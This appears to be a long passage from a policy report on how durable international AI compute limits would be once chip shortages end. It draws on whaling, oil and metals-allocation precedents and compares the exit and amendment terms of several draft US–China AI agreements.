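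Whaling countries repeatedly tried to change the whaling moratorium. In 2006 they won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that called it "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. Lifting the ban would have required 49 of those 65 votes, 16 more than they had. Nearly three years of talks on a compromise collapsed in 2010, as the Taipei Times (2010) reported. In 2018 the IWC again rejected a proposal for new catch limits on some species, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

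Japan announced that December that it would leave the IWC. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan’s Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) argued that the IWC had a duty to develop the whaling industry as well as conserve whales, and that 30 years of scientific dialogue had made no progress. By this account, the ban was unreasonable because whale stocks were recovering, and the voting rule made it impossible to change.

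A less flattering explanation is that Japan left the IWC partly because staying had become an expensive way to keep a declining industry alive. Japan spent public money on its Antarctic research hunt, which it ended when it left. Experts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* said the decision saved this money while letting the government look tough. They doubted that commercial whaling would be profitable, since fewer Japanese than ever ate whale meat. A campaign group, the Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018), also attributed the exit to the government's own costs rather than a dysfunctional IWC. Both explanations may be true, but neither suggests that Japan left to exploit a valuable resource that had become plentiful again.

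Japan still calculates catch limits with a procedure the IWC's scientists developed, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*. Some restraint therefore continued after Japan left the IWC, although Japan now decides for itself which species to hunt.

The moratorium was still in place at the end of 2026. At the IWC's meeting in Hobart that autumn, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling, but Grenada, which had not co-sponsored it, withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Two years earlier, members had backed the moratorium by 37 votes to 12 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*). With 49 votes cast, lifting the ban would have taken 37, so 13 votes would have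 been enough to keep it. The voting rule also obstructs stricter measures. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed in Hobart, as it had at several earlier meetings.

Only Iceland, Norway and Japan have hunted whales commercially in recent years, and Iceland may stop. Its government plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Icelandic whalers had caught 80 of their quota of 150 fin whales by 9 September 2026. *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026) reports that the country's last active whaling company expects to survive the bill because earlier attempts at a ban failed. In a June poll cited by Dnews, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and about a third supported it. A country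 can evidently come to accept a limit years after arranging to avoid it, if the forbidden activity becomes less valuable or less popular.

### How much one departure matters

A rule can formally remain in force while the parties it most constrains leave or never accept it. The whaling ban is the clearest example. Most of its supporters gave up nothing in 1982 and would give up nothing today, so the recovery of whale stocks never tested their commitment. They also have enough votes to keep the ban in place. The whaling countries, which stood to lose from the ban from the beginning, found ways around it.

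The whaling ban still achieves a great deal, because Norway's whaling does not oblige Australia to start. Whalers were still killing thousands of whales a year in 2010, but this was a small fraction of the catch in the 1960s. When a country left Kyoto, it did more harm, because its emissions affect everyone and its firms gain an advantage over competitors elsewhere. Even so, the European Union could continue to cut its own emissions and get some benefit. Naval limits depended on reciprocity, because once Japan was free to build larger battleships, Britain and the United States would have endangered themselves by keeping to 35,000 tons.

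A compute agreement would be much closer to the naval case, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to keep to a limit the other had abandoned. Many countries with few advanced chips might support a strict cap, and a three-quarters rule would let them keep it in the text indefinitely, but it would not restrain a great power that had objected or withdrawn.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They also find that in wartime countries have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Both points help to explain the whaling ban, which sets a limit of zero on a product with a shrinking market. Both also suggest that a numerical cap on chips would be harder to sustain, because it would still allow some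 chips, and governments and companies want them very badly.

Cost alone predicts these exits poorly. It explains much of Canada's exit and part of the timing of Japan's notice in 1934, but not why Russia refused a target it could have met easily or why the whaling countries objected before any stocks had recovered. In Kyoto and the naval treaties, governments also cared about who else had accepted limits and on what terms. A compute cap could fail for the same reason before it constrained anyone, for instance if one party came to see its share as an insult or a major chip-making country stayed outside.

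Three cases can't show how often such limits fail. These three are well known partly because members left publicly, and a different selection could be more encouraging. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, governments repeatedly tightened their limits as industry found cheaper substitutes. Costs and politics also changed together in the 1930s and in Canada, so nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if only one had changed.

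None of the three cases closely matches a chip shortage that ends. Whale stocks are the nearest equivalent, but they recovered over decades while demand for whale meat fell. New fabs could greatly increase chip supply in a few years, while demand was still strong.

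## What became of bodies set up to manage shortages

Governments set up bodies to manage the metals shortage of the Korean War, the oil crisis of 1973–74 and the chip shortage of 2021–23. Each time, supply recovered and governments had to decide what to do with bodies whose original job was over. They closed the metals body within three years, have kept the oil body for half a century, and have so far made little use of the chip bodies.

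### Sharing out metals during the Korean War

When the Korean War began in June 1950, factories in the United States and Western Europe were already using more raw materials, and rearmament added a huge new demand. Demand drove this shortage, as it did the memory shortage of 2026. The shortage of raw materials grew worse once Chinese troops entered the war, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. *The International Materials Conference in Retrospect* (Liebhafsky, 1957) contrasts "exporting as little, importing as much as possible" with sharing supplies fairly. It adds that the American economy was close to full employment, so extra materials would probably have to come from new mines and plants instead of idle ones.

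In early 1951 the United States, Britain and France set up the International Materials Conference in Washington. *The International Materials Conference* (Holyoake, 1952), by New Zealand's minister of agriculture, describes how it worked. A Central Group of eight countries and two regional organisations monitored raw materials in general, while seven committees, each with about a dozen producing and consuming countries, dealt with particular materials. In all, 27 countries took part. The Central Group could not overrule a committee, and a committee could only make recommendations to governments.

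A committee began by finding out how much of a material was available and how much countries wanted. By April 1951, the copper, zinc and lead committee had agreed on a questionnaire about needs and production in 1951 and 1952, and had written to the main countries outside the committee, according to *International Materials Conference* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Where supplies fell short, the committee drew up a plan for the next quarter. The plans for metals covered all the output available to member countries and recognised three kinds of need: defence, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use. *International Materials conference* (1954) explains that the Conference had no metal to distribute, so each government had to carry out the plan with its own controls.

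An allocation entitled a country to use or stockpile a certain amount of a material in a given quarter, from imports or its own production, but did not guarantee that the country would find it. Hansard compares Britain's allocations in late 1951 with what British users received, or were expected to receive, under them.

| Material and quarter of 1951 | Allocation, metric tons | Available to users, metric tons | Share |
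|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur, third | 106,300 | 103,800 | 98% |
| Tungsten, third | 695 | 653 | 94% |
| Molybdenum, third | 515 | 478 | 93% |
| Copper, fourth (forecast) | 91,960 | 83,900 | 91% |
| Nickel, fourth (forecast) | 5,088 | 5,088 | 100% |

The International Materials Conference also allocated copper to small users. Israel's share for the second quarter of 1952 was 100 tons, according to JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952).

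Sulphur was the hardest to divide, judging by Holyoake's account. Countries put their cases in writing and in person before each quarter's allocation. Late in 1951 the members reopened the formula and rejected several proposals. A working party of five countries then produced one that the committee adopted for the first half of 1952. Nine countries recommended it to their governments, Britain, India and three others passed it on without a recommendation, and Australia and Sweden said they could not recommend it. All the governments eventually accepted it, some with reservations.

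Holyoake says governments always accepted the allocations because a committee with no power to compel them had to propose something reasonable. Downs and colleagues would caution that a good record of acceptance may only mean that the plans asked for little. But the United States probably did give something up, since it was the richest buyer and could have outbid most of the others for scarce copper and nickel.

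Two of the committees, those for cotton and wool, never allocated anything. A better crop in 1951 relieved the cotton shortage, and the wool committee could not agree on a plan. By the time it met, the wool shortage had begun to ease. The American military had cut its estimate of the wool it needed by 15 per cent, and Australian prices had dropped by 20 per cent. According to the 1951 summary in *International Organization*, the Australian government refused an American request to accept allocation and said it would not give up its wool auctions short of a general war. Australia was a seller, so it had little to gain from a scheme meant partly to hold prices down.

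### How the committees closed

In its March 1952 report, the Conference expected shortages to continue. As the urgent problems eased, it expected the committees to take on longer-term work, including studies of future needs and supplies. A metal-finishing trade review from February 1952, archived online by NMFRC, also offered little hope of relief, because defence needs were still rising. Within about a year, the Conference had stopped allocating copper.

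| Date | Committees | Materials under allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1952 | 7 | 8 |
| November 1952 | 4 | 6 |
| After 15 February 1953 | no more than 4 | no more than 4 |
| End of 1953 | 0 | 0 |

The committees for wool, cotton, and pulp and paper closed in September 1952, according to Hansard (1952). By November the Conference had also stopped allocating zinc and newsprint, and was still allocating only copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt.

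Cobalt and copper followed in early 1953, as the Department of Mines and Technical Surveys' *The Canadian Mineral Industry 1953* reports. World copper supply roughly matched demand by then, and Chile was holding large stocks, hoping to sell above the world average price of about 30 cents a pound. Sulphur users could generally get all they needed in 1953, even before two new mines opened in Louisiana and Texas late that year. The committee for manganese, nickel and cobalt disbanded at the end of December, once nickel supply had improved, and the Conference ended after less than three years.

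The allocations became unnecessary even though demand for cobalt stayed high. Its price rose to $2.60 a pound in November 1953, months after the Conference had stopped allocating it. Buyers could find cobalt if they paid for it, partly because governments had encouraged more mining. Canada had offered its mines a premium price since March 1951 and reached its target of 600,000 pounds of recoverable cobalt in early 1953. It then cut the price but kept the scheme going until March 1954, so this national scheme lasted three months longer than the Conference.

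Britain was also slow to give up its own controls. It controlled trade in lead until 1952 and in copper and zinc until 1953, according to Fastmarkets' *MB Centenary*, although international zinc allocation had ended in 1952.

In January 1942 the United States and Britain created an earlier body, the Combined Raw Materials Board, to share out materials for the war. It also closed, in December 1945, about four months after Japan surrendered.

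### The longer-term work that never came

The Conference had several chances to become more permanent. In November 1951, a British minister told Parliament that the tungsten and molybdenum committee was working on a long-term agreement with minimum and maximum prices. Such an agreement would still have been useful in a glut, because producers would have wanted the minimum price.

The following April, a member of Parliament suggested widening the Conference's task to include stabilising prices and the orderly sale of stockpiles once rearmament was less urgent. The minister replied that stockpile disposal was unlikely to become an issue soon and pointed to other arrangements for discussing commodity problems, according to Hansard (1952). In March 1953, after the Chancellor of the Exchequer had visited Washington, another minister said the two governments had not discussed the Conference's future,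 according to Hansard.

By then the Conference had powerful opponents in the United States. The American government had used the Defense Production Act, which gave it control over materials and prices, to make its own industry keep to the allocations. According to Stricker (1956), in *International Commodity Agreements*, Congress amended the law in 1952 to restrict the Conference's influence and barred the State Department from spending money on it. His account is hostile, because he worked for General Motors and thought the Conference was seriously hampering American industry. Congress acted while the Conference was still allocating at least six materials, so the United States, which probably gave up the most, had turned against the arrangement before supply had fully recovered.

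It's hard to say whether plentiful metal or American hostility did more to end the International Materials Conference. Its committees closed one by one as each shortage eased, as one would expect if they had run out of work. American opposition better explains why nobody gave them other work. The Conference was also a light structure, with vice-chairmen who served for six months at a time, as *International Materials Conference* (1952) notes. In late 1952 the Central Group could still recall any committee if a shortage returned, but that gave governments no reason to pay for the body in the meantime.

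Governments limited how much copper a country could use only while copper was scarce, and dropped the quotas as soon as there was enough. A compute cap, by contrast, would be needed mostly after the chip shortage had ended.

### The oil agency that outlived the oil crisis

The International Energy Agency (IEA) also began as a response to a shortage. Sixteen industrial countries founded it in November 1974, after Arab oil producers had cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. The founding treaty required members to keep emergency oil stocks, prepare ways to cut consumption, and share oil with each other in a large enough disruption.

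Members have never activated the sharing system, though they have rehearsed it several times. It came closest to use in 1979, when a revolution in Iran interrupted exports. The group's total loss stayed below the 7 per cent that would have triggered sharing, but oil prices more than doubled as companies and governments rushed to buy. Members promised to cut demand by about 5 per cent, with uneven results. Keohane, who studied the agency's early years, thought it did better in 1980, when war broke out between Iran and Iraq and members discouraged one another from panic buying. They also had much larger stocks by then, which would have calmed the market anyway.

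In 1984 the members of the International Energy Agency added a more flexible procedure, which let them consult quickly and release oil from their stocks together even if the loss of supply was much smaller than the 7 per cent required under the original procedure. They have used the newer procedure ever since. The agency therefore adopted its most useful emergency tool ten years after it was founded, while oil prices were weakening.

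Other early commitments faded. In 1976 members agreed not to let imported oil sell in their markets for less than $7 a barrel, because they feared a price collapse would ruin investments in other kinds of energy, but the price never fell that far. In 1977 they also set a goal of importing no more than 26 million barrels a day as a group by 1985, and they lowered it after the crisis of 1979. High prices and a recession then reduced oil consumption so much that the goal was no longer hard to meet.

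The import goal was the closest thing the agency had to a cap. It lost its force without anyone breaking it, because people wanted less imported oil. The risk for a compute agreement is the opposite, that demand will keep rising as supply recovers. If oil had become cheap while consumption was still rising fast, members would have had to choose between keeping to the goal and importing more oil.

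The price of oil fell from around $27 a barrel in late 1985 to near $10 by the following summer. The treaty that founded the agency for oil shortages had an initial term of ten years, which ended in January 1986, just as the collapse was starting. It would then continue unless a majority of the governing board voted to end it, and the board held no such vote. Members therefore never had to decide during the glut whether to keep the agency.

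### What kept the members in

The main continuing duty was to hold stocks. Each member that imports oil has to keep enough to replace 90 days of its net imports, up from 60 days when the agency began. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day must hold 90 million barrels, which would cost about $2.4 billion at $27 a barrel and $0.9 billion at $10. The glut therefore made the duty cheaper to meet. The US government's reserve grew from about 108 million barrels at the end of 1980 to about 493 million at the end of 1985, as oil prices fell.

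Leaving the IEA would also have saved many members very little money. European law already required European Community members to hold 90 days' stock of oil, so they would still have had to pay for storage. Investment treaties also last partly because governments gain little by leaving them.

The agency also had a permanent staff in Paris, housed within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which published data and forecasts and reviewed each member's energy policy. Its reliable figures on stocks and demand were useful to importers whether oil was scarce or plentiful. France, which had refused to join in 1974, joined in 1992, when oil was cheap. By 2024 the agency had 32 members.

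Its emergency role returned only after years of waiting. The table lists the coordinated releases and the amounts that members announced.

| Date | Cause | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including some other measures |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
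| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | War with Iran and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

The first release of oil came more than 16 years after the agency was founded. In 1988, someone judging the agency by its use of emergency powers could reasonably have called it obsolete. The March 2026 release was more than twice the size of the two 2022 releases combined, though it equaled only about four days of world oil consumption.

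The IEA's position isn't entirely secure. Its stock requirement depends on net imports, so it no longer binds the United States, which now exports more petroleum than it imports. The agency's newer work on climate and clean energy has also given it new opponents. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the IEA or leave, because he considered its forecasts of oil demand unrealistic. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that governments carry out few such threats.

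### Chip arrangements that arrived late

The chip shortage of 2021 began when carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered, there weren't enough chips, and carmakers had to stop production lines around the world. In the second half of 2022, demand for phones and computers fell and unsold memory chips piled up. World chip sales dropped about 8 per cent in 2023.

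Governments had meanwhile designed several arrangements to handle the next shortage.

| Arrangement | Took effect | What it lets governments do |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US early-warning mechanism | December 2022 | Share signs of disruption and consult each other |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement | February 2024 | Call an emergency meeting and ask partners for help |
| Crisis powers in the EU Chips Act | September 2023 | Demand information from firms, give some orders priority and buy chips jointly |

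All of them took effect after the general shortage had begun turning into a glut, although some carmakers were still short of particular chips. The European Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, when the shortage was severe, and it came into force 19 months later. By contrast, the International Materials Conference was allocating sulphur within months of its creation, because it needed no treaty and could only make recommendations. A compute limit would need much firmer commitments. If governments started negotiating one because chips were scarce, chips could easily be plentiful by the time it applied.

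During the glut, the United States and the European Union also used the early-warning mechanism to follow the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, after China restricted exports of both in 2023. In April 2024 they extended the mechanism for three years. By then they were also worried about overproduction, and planned to exchange information on Chinese subsidies for older kinds of chip. Their joint forum, the Trade and Technology Council, held its last ministerial meeting that month, and the Trump administration did not revive it in 2025.

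The Indo-Pacific agreement has 14 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India. They held talks on it during the glut of 2023, but it came into force only in 2024. Members then set up a council to work on supply chains in normal times and a network for crises. Any member can ask the crisis network for an emergency meeting, but the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to hand over chips. The members chose semiconductors as one of their first subjects for joint planning.

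The EU's crisis powers are the strongest of the three on paper. If a serious shortage threatens critical sectors, the Commission can propose a "crisis stage", which the member states can approve. The Commission can then require certain fabs, mainly those that have received special status or public money under the Act, to put orders for critical products first. Firms that refuse can be fined.

The EU Chips Act had its first serious test in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from the firm's Chinese plants. European carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production. Officials from the member states met under the Act to exchange information, but the EU did not declare a crisis stage, and exports resumed mainly through diplomacy.

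It did not declare one in the first months of the memory shortage either, up to early 2026, even though prices were already rising steeply. A formal declaration is a legal act, so it would be public. Use of the other two arrangements is harder to judge, since officials can exchange warnings privately. Neither had led to a publicly announced emergency response to the memory shortage by that time.

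They would do little about memory, for practical reasons. Europe has had no large DRAM producer since the German firm Qimonda collapsed in 2009, so ordering European fabs to prioritize memory would produce hardly any. Expensive laptops and phones are also unlikely to count as a threat to critical sectors. The Indo-Pacific agreement includes the home countries of all three producers of high-bandwidth memory, but its members' interests differ. High prices hurt American and Japanese electronics firms but bring huge profits to South Korea's memory makers, which, like Australian wool growers in 1951, have little reason to help their customers.

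These arrangements may last until another glut, which *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists among the risks of the current boom. They would probably survive it because they cost little to keep. A law remains in force until somebody repeals it, and a list of officials to call in an emergency needs little funding.

### Duties that become easier when supply returns

The contrast between the Conference and the IEA suggests that a body set up to manage a shortage lasts longer if it has regular work. The Conference mostly divided up scarce goods, so it lost its purpose when they stopped being scarce. The IEA had staff who checked stocks and published data, which gave it a function between emergencies. Under a compute agreement, the equivalent work might be counting chips or investigating AI incidents.

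But the two differed in many other ways. The IEA was based on a treaty, whereas the Conference could only make recommendations. Oil importers had good reason to expect another crisis, since a few exporting countries still supplied much of their oil. The American government had wanted the IEA from the beginning, while Congress had tried to deny the Conference funding. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, and regular work may have mattered less than American support.

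The IEA's main duty was to store oil, which protects a government even if other members neglect their stocks and becomes cheaper when supply recovers. A compute cap, by contrast, makes a government safer only if its rivals also comply, and complying means forgoing more chips once supply recovers.

The chip arrangements are even weaker evidence. None of them limits how many chips a country may own or how large a training run may be, so a government can belong to all of them and buy as many chips as it likes. Their survival is therefore little indication of whether a government would accept less compute than it could afford.

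The members of these bodies were also mostly friendly countries helping each other through a shortage. According to Stricker, governments put the Conference outside the United Nations to keep the Soviet Union and its allies from having a say in its decisions. China is not a full member of the IEA, and the newer chip arrangements partly reflect a wish to depend less on Chinese suppliers. A compute agreement would have to bind two rivals, the United States and China, each of which would see the other's new chips as one of the main dangers.

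## What draft AI agreements say about ending, and how long their authors expect them to last

Few authors have worked out how an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would end. Scher and colleagues want the agreement in the MIRI draft to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, and they attach severe consequences to leaving. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compute limit that would end after five years unless the parties extend it or agree on conditions for relaxing it. In its Plan A, the AI Futures Project would let computing power grow under supervision, and it gives such a deal only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good condition.

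The draft agreements all support limits on AI, and none addresses an agreement signed during a chip shortage. Their terms are still relevant because similar terms would determine what a government could do once new fabs opened.

### Changing the limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and only by consensus. The United States and China would be the Council's first two members, so either could block any amendment. The other parties could only make recommendations.

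A technical body would manage the numerical limits, such as the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It could change them as AI developed, but either council member could veto a change. If supply recovered and American companies wanted a higher limit, China could block the increase. Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules.

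The veto also makes the rules hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The rules may well need tightening as algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, the original 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and two after two years to stay as strict. By the first review conference, it would have to cover single chips. A fixed limit would stay as strict as it was at signing only if the draft's restrictions on algorithm research worked very well.

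Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need years of success at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. The draft articles don't make these conditions a legal test for ending the restrictions, so in practice the restrictions would end when the United States and China both agreed.

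The MIRI team doesn't estimate how long the agreement would survive. They want it to last as long as necessary but concede that this "may not be practical". They worry that countries outside the agreement, or secret state projects inside it, might persuade leaders to abandon the deal and build superintelligence themselves. They see plentiful chips as a reason to sign early, because tracking gets harder as hardware spreads and supply bottlenecks loosen, but don't include them among their examples of what might end the agreement.

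They also outline a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then move to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and adopt the full limits last. If governments took this route during a shortage, supply might recover before the limits applied, and the parties would then bear their full burden from the start.

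### New fabs under the MIRI draft

The draft has no separate rule on building fabs. Any fab that made AI chips would have to accept monitoring, and production would stop wherever monitoring wasn't possible. A monitored fab could run at full capacity unless the Executive Council unanimously imposed the optional yearly production limit. If the United States and China signed during a shortage and left the limit for later, they would have to agree on it after new fabs had given at least one of them a reason to refuse.

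The rules on AI chipmaking equipment are much tighter. Any sale or transfer, even within one country, would need the Council's unanimous approval, based on the risk that the recipient would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. A new fab for the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines, so the United States and China would each have a veto over most new capacity.

The importance of that veto would depend on the kind of disruption. If a blockade left the machines in place, fabs could restart as soon as monitoring was working. But if a war destroyed the machines, China could refuse to approve new ones for replacement fabs in, say, Arizona. The agreement would then prolong the shortage that had made it easy to sign, and a limit on chips would take longer to restrict anyone. The United States would be unlikely to accept this quietly, and might treat the veto as a reason to leave.

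Equipment for other kinds of advanced chip could move freely between parties, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same processes make both AI chips and smartphone chips. They leave the exact boundary to an annex. If that boundary were loose, a party could also get around the rule by building fabs for phone chips and converting them later.

The draft would also slow a recovery by restricting research on chip manufacturing and on more efficient AI chips. Chips normally improve a good deal every year. If the restrictions held, new fabs would mostly make existing designs, and the world's computing power would grow more slowly than if chips kept improving at their usual rate.

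### The price of leaving

A party could withdraw from the MIRI agreement if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms treaties often use this wording, which lets the departing government judge which events qualify, and it could presumably cite a rival's new fabs. The government would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-H100 size. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

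In principle, this removes the usual reason to leave when supply recovers. A government that wanted more chips couldn't get them by withdrawing, and the more fabs it had built, the more it would lose. But the rule also gives a government that wants to race a strong reason to skip the notice period, because it would lose the chips it needs by obeying the rule.

Inspectors could perhaps dismantle a small country's data centres, but they could not dismantle those of the United States or China without their cooperation. The draft therefore leaves former members open to "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving can fail, and give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

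### What earlier treaties say about their own end

Finke surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most of their exit terms deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. The table shows some of the treaties he discusses.

| Treaty | Term | Notice required | Departures |
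|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | unlimited | 3 months | none |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | unlimited | 12 months | none |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement | no end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
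| Montreal Protocol | no end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | none |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't leave a treaty on its own if the treaty has no exit clause. It can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

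A supply recovery might well transform the obligations under a chip cap, but it would probably fail the first test, because governments that signed during a shortage would know that companies were building new fabs. Finke thinks the rule is more likely to apply if a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

### A five-year term

Finke writes his own terms for an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training runs. No party could switch off another's chips, so loss of reputation would be the main penalty for cheating. He expects the parties to raise the cap in steps, and notes that a high enough cap would be the same as no agreement.

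He ranks possible conditions for raising the cap mainly by how accurately they show that the danger has fallen. He then considers how much freedom they leave governments, how easy they are to verify, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed end date does well on verification and precedent but poorly on accuracy, since AI may be just as dangerous when the date arrives. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but researchers don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

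A long period without serious AI accidents would be easier to check. But accidents with existing models reveal little about the safety of more powerful ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

His solution is to apply the cap first and work out the conditions for relaxing it later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before agreeing on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

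Five years is an awkward length for an agreement signed in a shortage. If replacing lost fabs took two to five years, the parties would have to decide on renewal either just as the cap began to limit them or after they had already given up a lot of computing power because of it. Under present conditions, an agreement signed in early 2027 would come up for renewal in early 2032, several years after the memory plants now under construction should open. A government that disliked the cap by then could refuse both the new conditions and the extension, without having to cheat or withdraw.

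### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is just starting to build a data centre for them. A member that gives notice that day should be free of the cap before the outsider's data centre opens, so the notice period can't be longer than the construction time.

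He assumes the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. According to figures he takes from Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about one gigawatt is 12 months, but builders have already finished one frontier facility in around four months, and he uses the shorter time. Most treaties require more notice, since four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

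The outsider in this example already has its chips. In a supply disruption, getting chips could take much longer than building the site, so members could safely accept a longer notice period. Once supply recovered, construction time would matter again. Four months might be too long under the MIRI threshold, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs a much smaller site, which builders could finish sooner. Finke acknowledges that his figure would change if construction became faster.

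Finke's four months is much shorter than MIRI's 12 because Finke and MIRI worry about different countries. Finke wants members to be able to keep up with an outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, want time to disarm the member that is leaving. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### More chips under supervision

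Plan A presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, mainly by slowing software progress while the world keeps building data centres. Forethought expects compute to grow a hundredfold by 2033, or about fivefold a year, well above the tripling of 2025.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, governments would supervise the fabs without limiting production. They would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors and inspectors to check. They would also look for existing chips in large data centres and trace the rest through sales records. The plan estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

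If 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips escaped supervision, about 300,000 would be in unknown hands. Under Plan A, these would become a tiny fraction of the total once the supervised stock had grown a hundredfold, and a secret project that relied on them would fall far behind. If the supervised stock did not grow, they would remain 1.5 per cent of the total.

Scher and colleagues reject this way of counting because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Which view is right depends on the threat one has in mind. A hidden project would need a large share of the world's compute to give its owner a lasting military advantage. But if any superintelligence would kill everyone, 300,000 chips are equally dangerous no matter how many other chips exist.

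### Even odds over ten years

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors at the AI Futures Project put the chance that their own Plan A happens at 3 to 15 per cent. They also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that figure applies to a deal already in force, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it largely intact for a decade is about 2 to 8 per cent.

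A constant risk of 6.3 per cent a year would amount to 48 per cent over ten years. The deal would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving three years intact and a 72 per cent chance of surviving five. The true risk is unlikely to be constant, because support for the deal would probably be strongest just after governments signed it, and the gains from breaking it would grow with every new data centre.

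The 48 per cent estimate looks far worse than the record of international organisations, only about 8 per cent of which ended within ten years. But the estimate includes serious impairment, so an agreement that kept its meetings and inspectors while its limits lost their force could count as a failure. It is also a judgement about a kind of deal that has never existed. The figure is more striking because it comes from people who want governments to try such a deal, and who would normally be suspected of optimism. Friedman credits them with honesty but objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

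Plan A could still be worth attempting at these odds. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes the plan's aim as slowing AI long enough for alignment research to get ahead, on the expectation that the treaty will eventually collapse. By that reasoning, five good years would be useful even if a race began in the sixth, as long as it was no worse than the race the deal had postponed.

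### Dry tinder

Forethought fears that if the Plan A deal broke down, the later race would be much worse, because the compute built during the slowdown would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion. Its critique calls this compute "dry tinder" and compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying the fire.

Algorithms that had been developed but banned would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to try this, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected another of planning to.

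How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary race were already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10 per cent, and a lack of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra compute could do great harm.

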